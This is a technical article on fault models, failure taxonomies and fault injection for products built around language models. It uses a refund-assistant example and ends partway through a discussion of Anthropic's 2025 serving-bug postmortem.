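# Fault models and failure taxonomies for deployed language model systems

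## Faults, errors and failures when a language model is a component

Fault models and failure taxonomies belong to dependability engineering, the branch of computing that studies whether people can justifiably rely on a system even though parts of it will go wrong. A fault model is a set of assumptions about what kinds of faults a system will meet, where and how often they will occur, and how long they will last. A failure taxonomy sorts observed failures by symptom, cause or both. Fault models matter most in fault injection, where engineers deliberately put a fault into a running system and watch how it responds.

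A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In many products it is one component, and other code writes its prompts, parses its outputs and acts on them. Anyone testing such a product by fault injection has to choose which faults to inject, and the choice affects the result because a product that handles slow tools well may handle wrong data badly.

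### The refund assistant

An online shop's customer-service assistant might handle a refund as follows. A customer writes that the headphones in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for the money back. The harness, which is the code around the model, puts this message into a prompt with the shop's instructions and sends the prompt to the serving software, which runs the model on graphics processors. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request to outside software, to look up order 4417. The harness passes the call to the order database, adds the reply to the prompt and runs the model again. The model then outputs a tool call to refund €45, the price the customer paid. The harness forwards this call to the payment service, and the model runs one last time to write a message to the customer.

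*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for faults, errors and failures. It defines a system's service as its behaviour as perceived by its users, which may include other programs. A failure is an event in which "the delivered service deviates from correct service". An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". A fault can lie dormant for a long time, and it becomes active when it produces an error.

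Avizienis and colleagues state that when component B receives service from component A, a failure of A is an external fault to B. Suppose the order database's software contains a line that ignores vouchers, and the customer bought €60 headphones with a €15 voucher. The line does no harm while customers pay full price. When the harness requests order 4417, the line produces an error, a wrong price of €60 in the database program's memory. The order database fails once its reply carries that price across the interface. For the assistant, this failure is an external fault. It causes an error in the assistant's own state, a prompt with the wrong price in it, which leads to a refund call and a payment of €60. The assistant has then failed, and its failure is an external fault for the shop's bookkeeping system.

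In their account, whether an error leads to a failure depends on the redundancy in the system and on what the system does next. The payment service may refuse to return more than the customer paid, which stops the error even if nobody wrote that rule for the purpose. Or the customer may accept a replacement, so the price never matters. An external fault can do harm only if an internal fault, called a vulnerability, lets it. In the example, the vulnerability is that the harness never compares the refund with the payment record. The database team and the harness team could each blame the other for the lost €15, and the definition allows for this disagreement by using the word "adjudged".

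Some sources use these terms in a different order. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 standard, in which an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. Readers comparing fault counts across papers have to check which scheme each paper follows.

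### Where a fault can enter

The refund assistant has six boundaries at which an engineer could find a fault or inject one.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message | The customer types order 4471 for 4417 |
| Weights and hardware | The model's stored numbers and the arithmetic on them | A bit flips in the memory that holds a weight |
| Serving software | Prompts in, tokens out | A bug in the routine that selects the next token |
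| Harness | Prompts, parsed outputs, saved conversations | A parser reads "1,200" as 1 |
| Tool interface | Tool calls and replies | The order lookup hangs, or returns the list price |
| Model output | Text and tool calls | A refund call for an order outside the return period |

*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) groups failures by six layers of the software stack, from the AI service that users see down to the infrastructure. The top layer includes badly encoded data, network delays and bugs in service code. This grouping suits a survey but is little help to a tester deciding where to place a fault injector.

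Some faults at these boundaries are less specific to neural networks than they seem. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of a car safety standard, points out that a fault catalogued under a network's "neurons" may be a conventional fault in the software that runs the network. It counts only defects in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set as machine-learning faults. In the refund assistant, such defects appear only at the last boundary, as wrong text or a wrong tool call, which is a failure of the model and an external fault to the harness.

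### The form of a failure and the persistence of a fault

One can describe how a component failed without knowing why. Avizienis and colleagues separate content failures, in which the delivered information is wrong, from timing failures, in which it arrives too early or too late. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between tools and agents (systems in which a model's outputs determine the next tool call). In that paper, content failures are small mistakes, plausible but wrong values, replies in the wrong format, and error messages in place of a result. Timing failures are late replies and calls that never return.

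Whether anything signals the failure matters at least as much for the harness. If the order database returns an error message, the harness can retry or pass the case to an employee. A wrong but well-formed reply of €60 triggers neither response. Avizienis and colleagues call this an unsignaled failure and reserve "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing. Iannillo and colleagues use "silent" for both. Their "silent drop" is a call that never returns, and their "silent content modes" are wrong or malformed replies without an error message. From here on, a silent failure is one that gives no error signal, and a call that never returns is a timing failure. Detectors also fail, as when a check in the harness raises a false alarm and blocks a correct refund.

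Persistence describes how long a fault lasts. A permanent fault affects every call until someone repairs it. A transient fault occurs once and passes without intervention, and an intermittent fault recurs, often in bursts. (Avizienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more broadly, for transient physical faults and for software bugs whose triggering conditions are too complex to reproduce.) Retrying a call works when the fault is transient but not when it is permanent. When the fault is intermittent, a retry may succeed and the next call may still fail.

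A short fault can leave a lasting error. As *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) notes, an agent sends its entire transcript to the model again at every step. If the order database wrongly returns €60 once and the correct €45 from then on, the €60 stays in the transcript and appears in every later prompt in that conversation.

### Fault models and failure taxonomies

Arlat's *Dependable Computing and Assessment of Dependability* describes a fault-injection experiment using four sets: the injected faults *F*, the system's activity *A* during the experiment, the readouts *R*, and the measures *M* that the experimenter computes from the other three. A fault model specifies *F*, and a failure taxonomy provides categories for *R*. Which failures result from a fault depends on the particular system and its workload, so nobody can derive one list from the other.

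Arlat also gives a rough formula that makes the gap concrete. The risk of failure is

Pr(fault) × Pr(error | fault) × Pr(failure | error),

where the vertical bar means "given". A fault model concerns the first factor, while records of failures reflect the whole product.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refund assistant's order database returns a wrong price in 1 request in 1,000, and that half of those wrong prices lead to a wrong refund. Suppose also that the payment service's reply goes missing in 1 request in 100, and that the harness's retry then pays the customer twice in 1 of every 20 such cases. Over 10,000 requests, wrong prices cause 10 × 1/2 = 5 bad refunds and missing replies cause 100 × 1/20 = 5. A taxonomy of bad refunds would show two equal categories, although missing replies are ten times as common as wrong prices. If the shop then gives every refund a unique number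 so that the payment service rejects duplicates, the double payments stop, but replies go missing as often as before. Predicting failures from faults is no easier, because the probability that a fault causes a failure depends on the system and isn't included in a list of faults.

Published taxonomies often mix causes with symptoms. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists fifteen failure modes, among them version drift and incorrect tool invocation. Version drift is close to a cause, and a tester can reproduce it by swapping the model. Incorrect tool invocation is a symptom with several possible causes, such as a misspelled request, a changed tool description or a bug in the serving software, so the tester has to choose one before injecting a fault.

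Yu and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers write an incident report after each failure, analysts extract recurring fault types and locations from the reports, and testers inject those faults. They reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and found that designers of injection tools pay too little attention to failure analyses.

Testers can avoid part of the search for causes by injecting at a later point in the chain from fault to error to failure. In one version, which Arlat calls error injection, the tester flips bits in registers or memory to imitate the consequences of a fault. Iannillo and colleagues inject at the tool interface, where the tool's failure is already an external fault for the agent, so a taxonomy of tool failures can serve as the agent's fault model. This approach is sound, but it does not supply frequencies. Their fault model reproduces each kind of failure's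 share of public reports, and they say these shares are not rates of failure in operation.

A fault model can also be wrong about how faults combine. Avizienis and colleagues explain that identical copies of a component protect against hardware faults, assuming the copies fail independently, but not against a design fault that every copy shares. For example, a harness that runs the same model three times and takes the majority answer will tolerate a transient hardware error in one run. But if the model misapplies the return policy in all three runs, the majority answer will be the wrong refund.

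### Why a language model is an awkward component

All of these definitions depend on knowing what correct service is. For the payment service, it means paying the amount in the call once, but for the model it is much less clear. The shop may instruct the model to be generous when goods arrive broken, and two experienced employees could disagree about a refund on the thirty-first day of a thirty-day return period. *Specifications* (2024) distinguishes a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which gives the information needed to verify the output, and argues that both are ambiguous for most language model tasks. The refund amount has a usable solution specification, but the decision to grant the refund may not.

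Dependability engineers already knew a milder form of this problem. Avizienis and colleagues warn that bought-in components may come with incomplete or incorrect specifications, and they concede that failures "can be subjective and disputable". *An Analysis of ISO 26262* argues that the failures of learned components are nothing new, since they too are incorrect outputs for some input. That argument holds where people agree on the right output, as they usually would about the refund amount, but it is much weaker for the decision and the wording.

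*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) observes that a misclassification does not by itself imply a bug, because no neural network guarantees complete accuracy. Engineers therefore measure how often a model fails, and that rate depends on the tasks its users bring. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of failure-free operation over a number of future tasks under an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over those tasks. The same model could be reliable for a shop with simple returns but unreliable for one with many disputes. The method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session and excludes agent workflows, where each step depends on earlier ones, so it does not cover the refund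 assistant.

The model's output also varies between runs that look identical. Much of this is deliberate, because serving software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Operators can switch to greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, but the output often still varies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this remaining variation to how computers round the results of additions. Rounding makes the order of additions matter. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Serving software processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time, and the batch size can change the order of additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one is selected, and the text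 diverges from there. According to a forum summary of this work, the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on standard vLLM, an open-source serving program, and got 80 different completions, but got only one when it used routines that keep the order of additions fixed.

The effect of batch size is hard to predict. In a single sweep with greedy decoding, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a prompt produced the same text when run alone, in a batch of 32 and in a batch of 128, but different text from token 58 onward in a batch of 8. Outputs can also vary when requests are sent one at a time. *Same Request, Different Answer* tested this over 80 tool-use episodes with greedy decoding and a fixed seed, varying only whether the server reused stored computations for the part of the prompt it had already processed. Without reuse, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten configurations.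 With reuse, the output of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, differed from the recomputed version in 37.4% of episodes at 16-bit precision and in 82.5% with weights compressed to four bits. The changed token may be part of a tool call. On a separate set of mathematics problems, some answers flipped between right and wrong, with no detectable net change in accuracy.

In those experiments, the server's answer depended on its stored state as well as the request, and was deterministic once the researchers restored that state. This complicates fault injection in two ways. First, a tester who compares one run with a fault against one run without it may attribute a difference to the fault when it came from the server, so each condition needs repeated runs or controlled server state. Second, a permanent bug can look intermittent. The parser that reads "1,200" as 1 always has the bug, but it misreads the number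 only when the model writes the comma.

Tracing a failure back into the model is harder still. A conventional program expresses its logic in control flow, as *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* puts it, whereas a network's logic lies in its weights, so a programmer has no faulty line of code to find. Researchers can look for the step in the transcript where things went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this task as predicting the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. In systems of several cooperating agents, the best method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) named the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%. The reference answers are themselves uncertain, since human annotations of the decisive step are costly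 and often ambiguous, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). Even a correct attribution identifies only an output, such as the second tool call, and not what in the weights or the training produced it. An engineer who wants to inject the model's own mistakes therefore has to specify wrong outputs and their frequency, without a known defect to copy.

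## How dependability benchmarking judges whether injected faults are representative

In ordinary software, engineers can copy real defects because every bug fix records one. Researchers in dependability benchmarking, which compares computer systems by how well they cope with faults, used these records to choose which faults to inject, then checked how closely the injected faults resembled real ones. They worked on operating systems, databases and C libraries, mostly before anyone built products around language models. Their checks also apply to such products, except where a check requires engineers to know the correct behaviour.

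### The parts of a dependability benchmark

A performance benchmark runs a fixed set of tasks, the workload, and measures how fast a system completes them. Vieira (2009) describes a dependability benchmark as a performance benchmark plus a faultload (the set of faults to inject) and dependability measures. For the refund assistant, the workload could be 1,000 recorded customer messages. The faultload could be 50 order lookups that hang and 50 that return a wrong price, and the measures could be the share of correct refunds and the reply time.

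In the early 2000s, the European Commission funded the DBench project to design dependability benchmarks for off-the-shelf components. According to CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, DBench was meant to help developers and users evaluate a system, find its weak parts, tune it and compare it with competing products. Innovations Report's *Waving goodbye to the blue screen* describes how researchers compared the ways Windows NT4, Windows 2000 and Windows XP misbehaved at the application level.

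One common measure is coverage, the probability that a system handles a fault correctly, given that a fault occurs. Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, writes it as

c = Σ h(f, a) × p(f, a),

where *f* is a fault and *a* is a sequence of inputs. The value of *h* is 1 if the system handles that fault under those inputs and 0 if it does not, and *p* is the relative probability of the combination. Suppose a harness handles every hung lookup but no wrong price. If hung lookups make up 80% of the faults, its coverage is 0.8. If they make up 40%, its coverage is 0.4, although nothing about the harness has changed. The number says little about real use unless the injected faults resemble the real ones, which is why benchmark designers care about representativeness.

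Natella lists four more requirements for fault injection in general. An experiment should be repeatable, which he defines as giving statistically equivalent results each time, so it can qualify even if a model's wording varies between runs. It should be portable, meaning that testers can apply it to different systems with little effort. It should also be non-intrusive, meaning that the code that injects faults and collects data barely changes the system's behaviour, and practicable in cost and time. Costa (2013), who built the fault injector DBench-FI, sets similar requirements in *Dependability Benchmarking for Large and Complex Systems* and adds that a faultload should be generally accepted. These requirements can conflict. For example, a faultload copied from one shop's incident log may represent that shop very well but be useless to anyone else.

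Costa also insists that the component receiving the faults be separate from the system under evaluation. Injecting bugs into the harness would change its code, so the tester would no longer be evaluating the harness that the shop uses. To compare two harnesses, the tester would inject faults into something both depend on, such as the order database. Generated bugs in a harness's own Python code are therefore better suited to testing the components around the harness than to comparing harnesses.

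### From bug fixes to fault types

Ram Chillarege and colleagues developed Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) to give software teams feedback on how they work. It sorts bugs into non-overlapping classes by the change that fixes them. If a large share of a team's bugs need design changes, the team should look at its high-level design phase. Because the classes describe changes to code, they also suited researchers who wanted to inject bugs into software. Christmansson and Chillarege (1996) used field data from one release of a large IBM operating system to derive errors that a tester could inject.

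Joao Duraes and Henrique Madeira then went through the published corrections to 12 open-source programs, among them the text editor Vim and two versions of the Linux kernel. Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues summarise the results in *Field Studies on Resilience*. The sample held 668 faults that programmers had found after release, so each had escaped whatever testing the project did. The table compares the distribution of these faults with Christmansson and Chillarege's. The open-source corrections contained no information about timing, so the researchers left out ODC's class for timing faults and rescaled the IBM figures.

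| ODC class | What the programmer got wrong | Open-source programs | IBM system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | A variable has the wrong value, or none | 21.4% | 22.0% |
| Checking | A check or condition is missing or incorrect | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Interface | Modules pass each other the wrong information | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| Algorithm | A procedure needs rewriting, without a design change | 40.1% | 43.4% |
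| Function | A whole capability is missing or wrong | 6.1% | 8.7% |

Duraes and colleagues read the similarity as a sign that the distribution depends little on the kind of program. If so, testers can use the distribution without field data from their own system, which they usually don't have. The evidence supports this only for the broad pattern. Vim alone supplied 249 of the 668 faults, and in Joe, another text editor, checking faults made up 44.9% and algorithm faults only 15.4%. Natella reports that later studies of Java programs found the same detailed fault types most frequent, but had to add types specific to object-oriented code.

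The ODC classes are too broad for a fault injection tool, since "algorithm fault" does not specify what to change in the code. Duraes and Madeira therefore classified each fault by whether code was missing (64.2%), wrong (33.1%) or superfluous (2.7%), and then by the construct involved. The most common types were a missing "if" together with the statements it controls, a missing function call, and a missing part of a condition. Twelve such types cover 50.69% of the faults. Natella lists 18 types, which cover 67.6%. Each of the 18 was at least as frequent as the average type and was not confined to one or two programs.

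So even a complete set of these types leaves out about a third of the faults in the sample. The figures for individual types are also rough. Duraes and colleagues count 71 missing function calls but elsewhere give a percentage that works out to about 58, and Natella counts 46.

Duraes and Madeira assumed that the specification was correct and that a fault was code that failed to implement it. These assumptions work for the harness and the payment service, but less well for the model, which has no faulty line to patch.

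### One operator on a code fragment

*Definition of Software Fault Emulation Operators* turned the field study into a set of operators, each of which reproduces one type of programming mistake. Together with the method for applying them, they form the Generic Software Fault Injection Technique (G-SWFIT). Suppose the harness contains this code:

```
if (amount <= paid && !refunded(order)) {
    send_refund(order, amount);
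}
```

It sends a refund only if the amount does not exceed what the customer paid and the shop has not already refunded the order. One operator imitates a programmer who forgot part of an "and" condition, a type that accounts for 7.89% of the faults in the field study. The operator finds a condition joined by "and" and deletes one part:

```
if (amount <= paid) {
    send_refund(order, amount);
}
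```

The fault stays dormant until a customer asks again for a refund on the same order, and the harness then pays twice. The field study includes a real fault of this type in Vim, which was fixed by adding the missing second half of a condition. Without it, the editor could display an error message when it should have skipped the command.

G-SWFIT makes such changes in machine code, because buyers of third-party software rarely have the source code. It searches for the instruction pattern a compiler produces for a given construct. A compiler would typically turn the condition above into two tests, each followed by a jump past the refund, and disabling the second jump has the same effect as deleting the second half of the condition. The search can go wrong, as Natella found by injecting more than 12,000 faults into the machine code of a satellite data-handling system and comparing them with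 faults injected into its source code. One cause of mismatches was the C macro, a piece of text that the compiler's preprocessor copies to every place the macro is used. A programmer's single mistake in a macro therefore appears in many places in the machine code.

### Faults that testing would have caught

Another common operator deletes a function call. In the same fragment, it could remove `send_refund`, so the assistant would never pay anyone. This imitates a frequent mistake, but any test of the refund function would reveal it within minutes. The double refund is much more likely to reach customers, because a test suite may well never request the same refund twice.

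Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2010), in *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*, measured how common this problem is. They used G-SWFIT to inject over 40,000 faults into a database system and ran its test suite about two million times. About 15% of the faults would not realistically have escaped testing. The problem looked much worse in *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2013), which reports more than 3.8 million experiments on three systems. Regression tests, which developers rerun after each change, consistently caught up to 72% of the injected faults.

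They proposed filtering the faultload by using classification algorithms to predict which faults would escape testing. Natella's thesis describes versions of this filter that use measures of code complexity, such as a function's length and the number of other functions it calls. The filter selects by location because how easily a fault escapes detection depends heavily on its file and function. Its results also depend on the quality of the test suite. If a project does little testing, almost any injected fault will count as one that could reach production, which may be accurate for that project.

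Whether a fault goes undetected depends on what triggers it as well as where it is. Some bugs occur every time the program gets the same input. Others depend on timing or on the state of the whole system, so engineers struggle to reproduce them. Natella calls the first kind Bohrbugs and the second Mandelbugs, and cites studies in which Mandelbugs made up 20–40% of software faults. Failures caused by Mandelbugs often disappear on a retry. G-SWFIT does not reproduce Mandelbugs because the field study had no data on timing.

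Natella tested how this omission affects an experiment on a fault-tolerant air traffic control system, which runs copies of a process so that one can take over from another. Most G-SWFIT faults became active early in the run and affected every copy in the same way, so the experiment left 35% of the system's possible states untested. He then injected timing faults and controlled the conditions that activate them, which cut that share to 5%. A tester faces the same problem with a harness that retries failed tool calls, because injecting only permanent faults would make the retries look useless.

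### Injected errors against actual interface errors

Many faults injected into code never become active during an experiment, which is another reason to inject errors at a component's interface instead. Older tools borrowed the bit flip from hardware testing, where it imitates a disturbed memory cell. Others insert boundary values, such as zero, −1 or the largest number a variable can hold. Both methods are easy to apply, but neither is based on observations of what bugs do.

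Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, made that observation on three widely used C libraries: SQLite (a database engine), Libxml2 (an XML processor) and Libbzip2 (a file compressor). They injected 2,957 code faults of the field study's common types, one at a time. For each fault, they recorded every value the library wrote to memory accessible to the calling program and compared these values with those from a fault-free run. They stopped at the first library call whose values differed, because later differences might come from the calling program's reaction to the first.

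In 61.8% of the runs, the output was correct and no error reached the interface. Where faults did corrupt interface data, 50–60% of them corrupted more than eight bytes, the most that one instruction on the test machine handles. The median for the three libraries was between 50 and 110 bytes, and some faults corrupted thousands. A flipped bit is therefore far too small an error to represent most bugs.

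The errors also occurred in combination. In 75.2% of the cases where a library call returned a wrong value, it had also corrupted memory, whereas tools that inject wrong return values leave memory intact. Many failures involved no wrong return value. Only 22.5% of SQLite's failures involved one, so a program that checked only return values would have missed most of them.

*Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* (Natella, Winter and colleagues, 2018) extended the work to ten programs and more than 10,000 faults, and examined the corrupted values. Bit flips were rare. Boundary values did occur, so the older practice of injecting them was partly right, but most of the corrupted data differed from the correct value by only a small offset. Errors were often silent (the paper reports 45.8%), and some components raised an error and corrupted data in the same call.

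The small offsets matter when testing plausibility checks. If the order database should return €45, a harness that rejects absurd prices will stop an injected −1 but accept €44. A faultload made only of boundary values would make that harness look safer than it is.

The interface errors that the 2014 title calls "actual" did result from bugs, but the researchers injected those bugs because they could not find enough real ones for particular versions of such mature libraries. Lanzaro and colleagues defend this by citing earlier comparisons of injected and real bugs, one of which covered 12 real faults and 24 injected ones in a small safety-critical program. Their results also concern bytes in the memory of C and C++ programs, so the 50-byte median has no obvious meaning for a tool's text reply. A tester could still use the same procedure by breaking the tool, recording what crosses the interface,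 and comparing it with the errors that the injector produces.

Where an error is injected also matters for interface errors. The 2018 paper describes an earlier Linux experiment in which errors injected at the calls applications make to the operating system did not represent faults in device drivers deep inside it. By the same logic, an error injected into a tool's final reply may not represent a fault several services further back.

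### Fidelity

A tester can choose a realistic faultload and still run an unrealistic experiment, because not every injected fault executes. In *Evaluating Distortion in Fault Injection Experiments* (2014), van der Kouwe, Giuffrida and Tanenbaum distinguish the input faultload, the faults that a tool puts into the code, from the output faultload, the faults that execute, each counted every time it executes. They call the difference "distortion". Fidelity is the degree to which the output faultload matches the intended fault model.

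Uneven activation of injected faults can skew the measured result. Suppose a tester injects 50 missing checks and 50 missing assignments, one per run, and the workload activates 10 of the missing checks and 40 of the missing assignments. If the system tolerates half of the active missing checks and 90% of the active missing assignments, it survives 5 + 36 = 41 of 50 active faults, or 82%. With the planned equal shares, the figure would have been (50% + 90%) / 2 = 70%. The tester can correct the result by reweighting it, but only after counting how many faults of each type became active.

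To measure such effects in practice, van der Kouwe and colleagues took programs that included compressors, a chess engine and Vim, marked every place where a tool could inject a standard fault, and counted how often each place executed. Because they injected no faults, they could use the same runs to calculate the output faultload for any single fault. Even similar programs differed widely. With workloads built the same way, the tests executed 74.1% of the compressor bzip2 but only 43.0% of gzip, another compressor.

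The code that did not execute differed systematically from the code that did. In bzip2, the tests reached 83.7% of the code for normal operation, 34.0% of the code that handles corrupted files, and none of the code that handles errors from the operating system. Faults in error-handling code were therefore the least likely to become active, even though they are among the most likely to survive into production. Some fault types, such as errors in array indexes, were also more common in the code that executed.

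Execution counts were even more uneven. A few places in the code executed an enormous number of times, while places that only some runs reached executed far less often, even in those runs. An experiment that mixes easily activated faults with well-hidden ones therefore tends to underrepresent the hidden ones. Van der Kouwe and colleagues recommend testing hidden faults separately, using inputs of realistic size, and adjusting the input faultload until the output faultload matches the plan.

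Language models add a complication because the model's output determines which tools the harness calls. If one model looks up an order once per conversation and another looks it up five times, a fault in 1% of lookups will affect about 1% of the first model's conversations and almost 5% of the second's. A benchmark that compares the two should report the faults that occurred in each model's run, since the same planned faultload can result in different faults for each model.

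### Six checks for a fault model

These studies give a tester six things to check before treating an injected fault as a stand-in for a real one. In the table's example, a tester wants to inject hung order lookups into the refund assistant.

| Check | Question | What the tester could do for hung lookups |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Does this kind of fault occur in comparable systems? | Look for hung lookups in the shop's incident log |
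| Frequency | Does its share of the faultload match its share in use? | Count hung lookups per 1,000 lookups in the server logs |
| Location | Is it in a place where real faults survive testing? | Find out which service hung, and during which operation |
| Persistence | Does it last and recur as real ones do? | See whether a hang affected one call or every call for ten minutes |
| Effect | Does it cause the same errors at the boundary? | See whether the harness received nothing or half a reply |
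| Fidelity | Did the faults that became active match the plan? | Count the lookups that hung during the experiment |

Fidelity can be checked without field data, so there is little excuse for skipping it. Frequency is usually the hardest to check because it requires a count of operations as well as faults. For example, a profile of tool faults drawn from public bug reports can support a claim about the types of faults but not about their frequency.

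A tester who injects errors at an interface can be less strict about matching the type and location of real faults, provided the errors have the same effect. A hung database and a broken network connection are indistinguishable at the harness if both leave it waiting without a reply. They may still differ in how long they last, and so in whether a retry helps.

### Rare, severe faults

An engineer at the shop might object that a fault's cost matters more than its frequency. Customers forgive a slow reply, but a single refund of €4,500 instead of €45 costs more than hundreds of slow replies. Yet if the fault behind that refund makes up one in 1,000 of all faults, handling it raises coverage by only 0.001.

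Field data may not contain the fault. In a random sample of 668 faults, a type that makes up one in 1,000 has about a 51% chance of being absent (0.999⁶⁶⁸ ≈ 0.51). Natella relays the field study's argument that types missing from the sample are probably very rare and would not affect the analysis of the common ones. That argument is reasonable for estimating an average, but it doesn't help the engineer who is worried about the €4,500.

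A benchmark can partly address this by including costs. Suppose a lookup hangs in 1 request in 100 and costs the shop €0.10 of an employee's time, while the large wrong refund happens in 1 request in 100,000 and loses €4,455. Over 100,000 requests, the hangs cost €100 and the wrong refund costs €4,455. The rare fault now dominates the result, as the engineer wanted, but the calculation still needs its frequency, because the shop can't tell from severity alone whether to expect this loss every month or once a century.

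Representativeness matters less when a test is not meant to estimate how a system will perform in operation. Natella separates fault forecasting, which predicts how well a system will cope in operation, from fault removal, which uses injected faults as test cases to find weaknesses and fix them. A stress test belongs to fault removal. It checks whether the harness stops a refund 100 times too large, for example, and the result is useful however rarely that fault occurs. Lanzaro and colleagues also consider representativeness less of an issue in traditional testing, where any invalid value is useful if it exposes a failure.

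Natella is stricter and wants representative faults in fault removal too, so that developers do not spend time defending against faults that cannot realistically occur. The two positions are compatible if a stress test drops the frequency check and relaxes the type check to require only that the fault could plausibly happen. Persistence and effect still matter, because an injected fault that behaves differently from the real one tests the wrong defence. The tester also has to confirm that the fault became active, because otherwise a pass does not show that the system can handle it.

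Combining the two kinds of test in one score makes the score misleading. If a tester adds 50 refunds of 100 times the correct amount to a faultload of 50 hung lookups and reports the percentage of faults the system survives, the rare refund fault gets half the weight, which reflects neither its frequency nor its cost.

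## Faults in the model service: Claude's degraded answers of 2025 and Microsoft's incident records

Most companies that build on a language model rent it from a provider and see only the prompts they send and the replies they receive. If the refund assistant starts giving worse answers, the shop's engineers can't search the provider's serving software for the cause. They have to rely on what providers publish, which is occasionally a postmortem (a detailed account of an incident, written by engineers after they resolve it) but more often a few lines on a status page. Microsoft researchers have also published counts from the company's internal incident records.

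### Misrouted requests and corrupted tokens

In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, reported that its answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three bugs in the serving software, with overlapping effects, caused the decline.

The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. Anthropic had set up these servers because it was preparing to offer the model with a context window (the most text a model can process at once) of one million tokens. Anthropic does not explain why servers for long prompts would do badly on short ones. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug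 affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The bad answers came in clusters, because a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to get the same server for follow-up requests. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a conversation of ten requests, and 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server. If each request is routed independently, about 77 customers get a bad answer, and most of them get only one. If the first request decides the server for the whole conversation, the bug affects only 8 customers, but all ten of their answers come from the wrong server.

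The rate also depended on where a customer bought the model. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells Claude, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's equivalent, Vertex AI. Yet about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server during this period.

The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to servers that run Claude on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear in that context. The answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, and generated code could contain obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back. Software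 can easily detect Thai characters in English replies, and Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

### A compiler bug that removed the most likely token

The third bug was in the step where the serving software picks the next token at random. Even absurd tokens have a small probability, so the software first discards the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 for Claude.

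Suppose the refund assistant has written "I have refunded €" and only five tokens can follow. With *k* = 3, the software keeps three of them and divides each one's probability by the sum of all three, so they add up to 1 again.

| Token | Model's probability | After correct top-3 | After top-3 that loses "45" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.70 | 0.78 | – |
| 60 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
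| 40 | 0.06 | – | 0.23 |
| 54 | 0.04 | – | – |

In the last column, the assistant can no longer write the correct amount. Greedy decoding would not help, because it would choose "60" every time.

Finding the most probable tokens takes time when the vocabulary is large and the probabilities are spread over many chips, so Anthropic used an approximate top-k routine. This is faster but can make mistakes among the least probable tokens it returns. In the example, it might return 45, 60 and 40 instead of 45, 60 and 15, which would hardly matter. But a bug in the compiler, the program that translates the software into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the routine drop the most probable token.

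This bug had been dormant for months. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when the temperature, the setting for randomness, was zero. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The software calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time, so two steps could identify different tokens as the most probable. In a simplified example, the most probable token has a probability of 0.4125, which rounds to about 0.4121 in the 16-bit format. If one step sets the 32-bit value as the minimum and the next compares the 16-bit value with it, the token is removed.

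In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), the engineers deployed new sampling code that fixed the rounding problem. They also removed the workaround because they believed they no longer needed it. But it had been hiding the separate bug in approximate top-k, and removing it made that bug active. One could name either the compiler's defect or the removal of the workaround as the fault. Anthropic switched to exact top-k, accepting a small loss of efficiency, and worked with the compiler's developers on a fix.

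The table describes the three bugs in the terms used so far.

| | Misrouting | Token corruption | Approximate top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
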